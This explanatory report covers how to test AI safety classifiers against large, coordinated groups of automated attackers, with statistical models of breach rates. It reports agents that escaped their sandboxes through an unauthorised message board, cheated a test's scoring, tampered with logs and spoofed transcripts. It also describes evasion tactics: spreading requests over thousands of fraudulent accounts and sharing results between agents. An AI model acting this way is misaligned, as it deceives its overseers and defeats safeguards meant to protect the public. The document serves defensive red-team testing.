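# Testing whether safety classifiers hold against many coordinated automated attackers

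## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a breach

A safety classifier is a model, separate from an AI assistant, that reads users' requests or the assistant's answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Developers put these classifiers around large language models (the text-generating systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT) mainly where a good answer could help someone do serious harm, for example with chemical or biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. People who want those answers look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. One person may search by hand, but someone who controls many automated agents (programs built on language models that send requests, read the results and try again) can search from thousands of accounts and let every agent learn from the others' failures. A classifier that stops one person might not stop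 a coordinated group of agents, and testing whether it does has to start with how the classifier handles a single request.

### One request through a guarded assistant

Suppose a user sends a chemistry question to an assistant with a full set of safeguards. An input classifier scores the question before the assistant starts to answer. If the score is high, the system blocks the question. Otherwise, the question goes to the assistant, which may still refuse because its developer has trained it to decline dangerous requests. If the assistant begins to answer, an output classifier scores the text token by token as it appears (a token is a word or a piece of one) and can stop the answer mid-sentence.

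When a classifier blocks a request, some systems refuse to answer. With Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, users see a notice that a classifier has blocked the request, and a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Logging and enforcement work more slowly. The provider records requests and answers, which its staff and other automated tools can search for patterns of misuse. It can then warn, suspend or ban the accounts involved, or require identity checks. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wanted the data to investigate jailbreaks and limit their effects. Testers should not assume that every account leaves such a record, however.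 Under the terms in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, eligible customers can use the successor model with no data retention until Anthropic's system for storing the data in the customer's own cloud is ready.

### Scores, thresholds and harmless users

A classifier's score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags and blocks any text that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter, so it flags more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The figures below are invented, for an assistant that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

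| Block above a score of | Harmful requests blocked | False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.05% | about 500 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.5% | about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 5% | about 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 4 more harmful requests and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones. Harmful requests are so rare that even a small percentage of the harmless ones outnumbers them. At the strictest setting, only about one flag in 500 is for a harmful request, so a single flag is poor grounds for banning anyone.

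A developer may still choose the strict setting. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the margin covered almost all biology questions at launch, and that an update in August cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Raising the threshold to achieve this would also have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic instead describes retraining the classifier on more careful rules, which can in principle block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through.

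### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic published the method in 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues). The researchers start with a set of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. It lists kinds of content to block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests in all these categories, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers also have the examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. They add ordinary harmless text and train the classifier on the combined data. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

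The output classifier has a harder job than the input classifier, because it must decide about an answer that is still unfinished. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after the first *T′* tokens. The sum penalises every estimate that is far from *y*. The other term, with weight λ, preserves the model's ability to predict the next token and stabilises training. In use, the answer stops at the first token where *p* exceeds the threshold.

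The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first in its design and thresholds, and it refused too much to be a commercial product. For the next version, they wrote a much longer list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, varied the training data further and used a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded assistant's, and the classifiers required 23.7% more computing. Those figures are for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The human attackers Anthropic invited tested only the prototype, so the best-known evidence of robustness and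 the low refusal rate come from different systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) changed the architecture to use an exchange classifier, which scores the request and the answer together. The older output classifier scored the answer alone, and some answers look harmless without the request. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers put a linear probe in front of it as a filter. The probe is a weighted sum of internal numbers that the assistant already computes as it writes, so it needs very little extra computing. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

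The probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold the exchange goes to the more expensive classifier for a second look, and since that is all a flag from the probe leads to, the probe can afford many false alarms. It sent on about 5.5% of traffic. For these exchanges the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

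In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts the combination beat either part alone, apparently because the probe and the separate classifier make different mistakes.

The large gain in 2026 was in efficiency, with the safeguard adding 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation had. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic advertises this as an 87% drop in refusals from 0.38% in 2025, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the previous generation refused in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison. An intermediate design, with two separate classifiers in sequence and no probe, refused 0.036% but needed eight times as much computing.

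### What counts as a breach

No classifier catches everything, so a tester has to decide beforehand what will count as failure. A breach is a harmful answer, graded as useful, that gets past all safeguards. Getting a harmful request past the classifier is not enough, since the answer may be wrong, vague or available in any textbook. In their trial, Sharma and colleagues put each target question to a model without safeguards, listed the details in its answers, and had a language model check how many of them an attacker's answer contained. An attacker's answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. This measure is rough, because long, rambling answers scored points through length alone. The fault can also lie outside the classifier. In the same trial, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the attackers after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

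A universal jailbreak is one method that produces breaches across most harmful questions in a domain, while a narrow jailbreak works on only a few. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal ones because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can neither check a doubtful answer nor fill the gaps between good ones. As an illustration, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and an attacker who can keep trying at each step will do better than 60%. The argument also applies less well to computer attacks, where one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) may be enough.

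Anthropic also defines a milder class, the minor jailbreak, which obtains only answers inside the safety margin. The classifier has failed to block an answer its developer meant it to block, but this does not count as a breach because the answer is very unlikely to do harm.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a finding of this kind. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, for the public, with the company's strictest safeguards so far, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off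 for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of his letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal bases in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require licences where goods might reach military intelligence. Neither power depends on how broad a jailbreak is. Anthropic replied the same day that the letter contained no details and that the company understood the concern to be "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

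The finding came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried other models on the same material. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak and gave an attacker nothing new. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the report, called the behaviour ordinary defensive work, in remarks collected by Willison (2026). Anthropic gave her the report, though she said the company was not paying her. More than 100 security experts and executives also asked for an end to the controls, in an open letter covered in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* (2026).

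Officials did not answer this argument directly. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The Geek's *Власти США требуют от Anthropic закрыть все способы обхода ограничений Fable 5*, a second-hand Russian account based on a WIRED article, reports that the administration also declined to debate severity once the National Security Agency had confirmed that the bypass worked. That position is partly reasonable, because a bypass found within days of release is evidence about how many others remain, regardless of how severe the first one is.

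On 18 June a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its order. Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations on 26 June, saying he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June and cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not clear what had changed officials' minds, and the statements it quotes do not measure how serious the jailbreak was. Both sides agree that a bypass existed, but the claim that it was narrow rests on Anthropic's own tests and on outsiders who found them persuasive.

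Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often. Government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic, the only source for this finding. By September the company had again changed what it blocks. Users of Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would presumably no longer count as a bypass. A tester therefore has to record what the classifier is supposed to block on the day of the test.

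Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries would rate as less severe on the effort measure. That seems right for a person at a keyboard, but a group of automated agents can easily retry many times.

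Attackers can also combine narrow jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues tallied each attacker's successes separately, and nobody had a universal jailbreak. But four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions, so the attackers together had answers to all ten at the half-detail standard. A classifier scores one exchange at a time, while a coordinated search consists of thousands of exchanges from accounts with no visible connection, and most of those exchanges fail or look innocent. It is unclear whether safeguards built to judge single exchanges can hold against attackers who share what they find.

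## Choosing the attacker to test against

A claim that a classifier "held" means little without a figure for how much the attacker searched for a way past it. The tester therefore has to choose an attacker and write down its resources before the test starts.

Six properties are enough to describe the attacker: the number of agents, the number of accounts, the query budget (the total requests the attacker can send across all accounts), money, time, and whether the agents share their results. Varying each one tests a different part of the safeguards.

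### How each quantity strains the safeguards

The more queries an attacker can send, the more likely they are to find a harmful request that the classifier misses. Suppose a classifier misses one disguised request in 100,000, and every such request has the same chance of being missed. An attacker who sends 500 will probably find no misses, while one who sends ten million should expect about a hundred.

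Using many accounts weakens the rules a provider applies to each account separately, such as a daily request cap or a ban after a certain number of flags. With 1,000 accounts, an attacker can send 50,000 requests a day while no account sends more than 50, and each ban removes only a thousandth of the attacker's capacity. Monitoring is also harder because each account's record contains little that looks odd.

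An attacker with more agents can pursue more ideas at once. A simple script could send ten million variants of one idea, but this would test the classifier only against that idea. Agents can read a refusal, drop the idea and try another, so using more of them is a harder test of how many kinds of attack the classifier's training covers.

Bans and retraining are less effective against agents that share results. Banning an agent that works alone can end its search and lose what it learned. But if agents keep a common record of what each has tried and whether the classifier flagged it, the others can still use what a banned agent learned, and they can all use a successful method before the provider retrains the classifier.

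Money makes sign-up checks less effective, because an attacker can use it to buy accounts, identities and computing. A patient attacker can stay under every daily cap and spread requests so thinly that monitoring finds little, but a long search also gives the provider more weeks to notice it and repair the classifier.

These quantities limit one another. If *A* is the number of accounts, *r* the number of requests each can send per day before a cap or ban stops it, and *D* the number of days, the query budget *Q* satisfies

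$$Q \le A \times r \times D$$

An attacker with 300 accounts that each send 90 requests a day for 30 days can send at most 810,000 requests. The attacker's budget also limits the number of requests. A tester who chooses these quantities separately can easily specify an impossible attacker, such as one who sends ten million requests from five accounts in a week.

### How many accounts attackers have had

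The best public evidence on attackers' use of accounts comes from disputes over distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell access to it in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, they gained access through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

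In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave enough detail about four later campaigns to calculate the average number of exchanges per account per day, shown in the last column below.

| Company accused by Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 850 |
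| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

The rates differ more than a hundredfold. If each company spread its requests evenly, a cap of 100 requests per account per day would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic by nearly 90% and left Moonshot's unchanged. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's rate was low because it was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a single-author preprint, that such relays may be impossible to recognise from the requests alone. A tester who assumes that every account in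 a large network will be busy is therefore testing against an easier attacker than those on record.

Bans did not end these campaigns either. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign over May, June and July. The operators could also redirect their traffic quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

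All these figures come from Anthropic, which is writing about its competitors, and they depend on it having grouped the accounts correctly. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It may have put some accounts in the wrong group and missed others entirely. For a tester, the size of a network matters more than whether it worked for Alibaba or somebody else, and at least one network has held 20,000 accounts.

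Other organizations describe activity on a similar scale, in less detail. A widely quoted figure of over 100,000 prompts comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). TechInformed describes the prompts as one cluster meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its reasoning. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, they concerned languages other than English, and Google's systems countered them automatically. The figure is relevant only to the query budget because it counts prompts, not accounts.

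On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to CyberInsider, the agencies say the activity has been going on since at least late 2024 and describe millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Khilar reports that they also describe automated failover, in which the attackers' software switches to another route when one closes. A White House memo quoted by Lawfare mentions "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The government may have got much of this information from the model providers, so it is weak independent confirmation, but it suggests that a single provider sees only part of what an attacker is doing.

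### Why copying a model is easier than searching for a breach

Most requests in a copying campaign are ordinary coding or reasoning tasks. They contain nothing a safety classifier should flag, and the assistant answers them in full. When an attacker searches for a breach, most attempts fail, and many are flagged, which gives the provider grounds for a ban. An account that lasted through weeks of copying might be banned within a day of searching for a breach. The campaigns therefore show how many accounts an attacker can obtain, but not how many requests those accounts could send once the classifier starts flagging them.

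One episode in Anthropic's September account comes closer to a coordinated search. An unnamed company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would expose the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a much larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked. The safeguards in this case protected Anthropic's trade secrets, not the public.

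Zhipu, by contrast, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 after the model's safeguards had degraded the results. Its staff turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' protection to be weaker. Strong safeguards therefore defeated an organisation with hundreds of accounts, at least for this purpose. But Zhipu had other models to use, and testers should not assume that an attacker will give up early. An attacker who needs help that only the best-guarded model can give would have more reason to continue.

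The same publication describes biologists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. One bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones. Another case involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists and some with links to military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The operator also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. They were trained professionals, so their cases are some evidence of how patient and persistent individual users can be, but little evidence of what a novice could do with the answers.

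There is very little public evidence on how much attackers spend. Proxy services often pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program charge its usage to a customer's account. According to Anthropic, one group of extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks. Estimates of an attacker's costs based on the provider's price list will therefore tend to be too high.

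### What agents do when they can share results

None of the copying campaigns shows what many agents can do together. The clearest case so far is an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI then let three outsiders work on its premises for a total of six days: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

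The agents worked in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. As the investigators reconstructed it, their aim was to learn how the scoring program worked.

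Results can evidently spread through a group of this size even when its developer has tried to prevent it, and they would presumably spread more easily if an attacker wanted the agents to share. The four hours also matter, because a provider that needs a day to repair its classifier would have been far too slow. However, about 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so a tester should not assume that 1,200 agents do 1,200 times the work of one.

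The incident is much weaker evidence about safety classifiers. The agents attacked computer infrastructure and a scoring program rather than trying to get harmful answers out of a guarded assistant. They ran on OpenAI's own computers, so they needed no accounts or payment. They also used models from one of the world's leading developers, whereas an outside attacker may have to use weaker ones.

noze mentions another finding that affects anyone who plans to run such a group as a test: 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If a tester's own agents can falsify their records, the count of breaches has to come from logs that the agents cannot change.

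Two other reports describe automated attacks without a large group of attackers. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver reported in *Nature Communications* that reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer) can look for ways past other models' refusals with little human help, though their attackers worked one at a time and did not share results. Anthropic also describes a hacking group that it links to Russian espionage. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software, and rebuilt the software until the products no longer did. Security products differ from safety classifiers, but a classifier would face the same loop of trying, reading the result and changing the attempt.

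### Three attackers for a test

The table below gives three attacker profiles based on this evidence. The lone novice's query budget and time come from the bird flu researcher, who was not a novice but whose persistence a novice could match. The funded group has roughly as many accounts and requests as Zhipu's campaign, but spread over a month instead of ten days, so each account sends about 90 requests a day. The group shares results the way the unnamed company did after its 12,000 trials.

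The large agent fleet has as many agents as the Hugging Face incident, as many accounts as the biggest proxy service, and as many requests as Alibaba's campaign. Nobody in the cases above had all three, so the combination is an assumption. The figures are at least consistent with one another, since each account would send about 80 requests a day and each agent about one a minute. These figures describe what the attacker starts with, and bans would reduce the number of requests that reach the assistant.

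All the budgets are assumed. They include two cents per request, with the rest for accounts and staff. An attacker with stolen cards would need less money.

Which profile to use depends on what the developer claims. Anthropic says that its biology classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A novice could buy or copy a jailbreak that a much larger group found, so developers still have to test this kind of classifier against such groups, unless they can show that the groups' methods would not reach anyone else.

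| Quantity | Lone novice | Funded group | Large agent fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 (assumed) | 50 (assumed) | 1,200 (sourced: Greenblatt) |
| Accounts | 1 (assumed) | 300 (sourced: Anthropic, rounded) | 20,000 (sourced: Anthropic) |
| Query budget | 3,000 (sourced as "thousands": Anthropic) | 800,000 (sourced: Anthropic, rounded) | 150 million (sourced: Anthropic, rounded) |
| Money | $200 (assumed) | $50,000 (assumed) | $5 million (assumed) |
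| Time | 4 weeks (sourced as "several weeks": Anthropic) | 30 days (assumed) | 3 months (sourced: Anthropic) |
| Shared results | No (assumed) | Yes (sourced: Anthropic) | Yes (sourced: METR) |

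## How search power grows with more attackers and shared results

Whether the three attackers described above can send enough queries to find a breach depends on how often a single request succeeds and how much they learn from failed requests.

### Attackers who learn nothing

The simplest case is an attacker who sends requests blindly. Each request has the same small chance *p* of producing a breach, and earlier failures do not change it. One request fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* requests all fail with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

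$$P(\text{at least one breach}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The second form is very close to the first when *p* is small. The table below assumes an invented success rate of one request in a million.

| Requests sent | Expected number of breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (lone novice) | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 660,000 | 0.66 | about 48% |
| 800,000 (funded group) | 0.8 | about 55% |
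| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 150 million (large agent fleet) | 150 | nearly 100% |

At small budgets, doubling the number of requests almost doubles the chance of a breach, but the gains shrink as the budget grows. A million requests produce one breach on average, though 37% of attackers with that budget would find none and others would find two or more.

In this formula, the chance of success depends only on the total number of requests. One agent that sends 800,000 requests has the same 55% chance of success as 800 agents that send 1,000 each, although the 800 agents finish much sooner. As long as the agents learn nothing, adding more of them does not make any single request more likely to succeed.

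By the same formula, a classifier's *p* would have to be lower than about one in three billion to keep the large fleet's chance of a breach below 5%.

### What a clean test can establish

A tester does not know *p* and has to infer it from a limited number of tries. Suppose that *m* tries produce no breach. If *p* were large, this would be an unlikely result, so the tester can rule out every value of *p* that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

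$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a bound with 95% confidence, so a tester who uses it repeatedly will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

After 300,000 tries without a breach, *p* could still be as high as one in 100,000. At that rate, an attacker with a million requests would expect ten breaches and almost certainly find at least one. The true value may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot show it.

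Together, the two formulas imply that a tester who wants to say with 95% confidence that an attacker with *n* requests has less than a 5% chance of a breach needs about 58 times *n* clean tries. That means about 47 million tries for the funded group and almost nine billion for the large fleet, and either test would cost far more than the attack it is meant to rule out.

The bound also applies only to attempts like the tester's own. If the tester sends 300,000 clumsy requests, the result bounds only the success rate of clumsy requests, and a skilled attacker may do much better. A grader that misses some breaches causes a similar error, because the tester then records a test as clean when it wasn't.

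### Why some questions hold out longer

So far *p* has been a single number, but in practice it varies, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. A model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%, so a test that used only the most likely answer could not have told the two models apart.

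These models had no separate classifier, and a good one would have stopped many of the harmful answers, so the figures can't be used to estimate *p* for an assistant that has one. They do show that a failure can be too rare for an ordinary test to find but common enough for an attacker to find with thousands of tries.

The wording of a question also affects the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions, 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it went from about one in a million to 19%.

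The attacker's skill also affects *p*. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the agents are weak, *p* may therefore be so low that even a thousand of them cannot make up for it. A clean result from weak agents, like one from clumsy requests, may not show that the classifier would hold against more skilled attackers.

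Despite this variation, the breach formula gives the right answer with the average *p* if every try draws a new question and a new wording at random from the same pool. The formula fails when attackers keep retrying the same questions, each with its own fixed *p*, and the tester wants to know what share of the questions will still be unanswered after many tries.

The next table compares two invented sets of questions. In the first, every question has a *p* of 1%. In the second, *p* varies from question to question but still averages 1%. (It follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 49.5.)

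| Tries per question | Still unanswered if every *p* is 1% | Still unanswered if *p* varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 7% |

With one try per question, the two sets look identical. After 1,000 tries, practically every question in the first set has been answered, but more than a fifth of the questions in the second are still unanswered. The attacker gets answers to the easy questions early, so the remaining questions have an unusually low *p*.

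After *k* tries, the remaining questions are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. If the share of questions with *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x* to the power *b*, then the share still unanswered after *k* tries is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big] \approx C\,k^{-b}$$

where *C* is a constant. This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the unanswered share by the same factor, which is about 3.2 in the table, where *b* is one half. For any single question the chance of surviving still falls exponentially, so that each additional try removes the same fraction of what is left. The power law comes only from averaging over questions with very different values of *p*.

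In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if very low values of *p* are spread in this way. They tested this on earlier records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of repeated attacks on several commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests. Failure fell exponentially on individual items, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attackers got past it on every request within their budget, leaving no resistant requests to slow the average's fall.

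Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, cover both cases with one expression. The unanswered share after many tries behaves like

$$C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

The power law remains if some questions are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, because μ is then zero. If even the safest question has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential part eventually dominates. In the experiments, a stronger commercial model stayed close to the power law under attack, while a small open model moved to the exponential pattern. If a tester sees the unanswered share start to fall faster than a power law, the attacker has probably found a method that works to some degree on every question.

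The slow decline of a power law is not reassuring when an attacker needs only one answer, because the time to the first breach depends on the easiest question. The hard questions determine how long it takes to get answers to all of them.

### Forecasting a large search from a small one

Since nobody can run billions of tries, several groups have tried to predict the results of a large search from a small one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make 100 tries per question and predict what share of the questions the attacker will have answered after 1,000. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each question, which gives them an exponent α. If *S* with a subscript is the share answered after that many tries, their forecast is

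$$S_N = 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if the attacker has answered 60% of the questions after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful questions with three automated attackers, two target models and two graders, for twelve combinations in all. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each question's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its weakness is that it assumes a question with no successes in 100 tries will never have one.

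Nine of the twelve improved forecasts were still too low, the worst by six points, and in a safety test a low forecast understates the risk. The targets were also easy, with attackers eventually answering more than 70% of the questions in every combination. If a classifier is good enough that a test produces no breaches on any question, this method has no successes to fit.

In the comparison, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. A tester who picks the attacker that does best in the first few tries may therefore pick the wrong one for a search with many tries.

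*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits the distribution to the raw counts of successes and tries, and divides the tries unevenly between questions to get more from the same budget. It finds that an earlier fitting method, which sorted success rates into discrete steps, gave too much weight to very low rates. This kind of error would make the remaining questions look more resistant than they are.

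Another approach works even when no attempt has succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each request, even if that probability is one in a billion, instead of recording only success or failure. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities.

They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

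$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. For many distributions the points at the extreme end lie close to a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*. Extending this line gives the score that only one request in *n* should exceed:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope is negative, so the score rises with *n*. Suppose, for illustration, that the best request in 100 succeeds about once in a million tries (a probability of 10⁻⁶) and the best in 1,000 about once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line holds, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about −2.7 for the best in 10,000 and −1.8 for the best in 100,000. From 1,000 requests that almost always failed, the tester would predict that the best of 100,000 would succeed about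 1.7% of the time.

With the individual probabilities in hand, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the attacker sends each request once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is the breach formula with a different *p* for each try.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared its predictions with the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any useful answer. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the same models before safety training.

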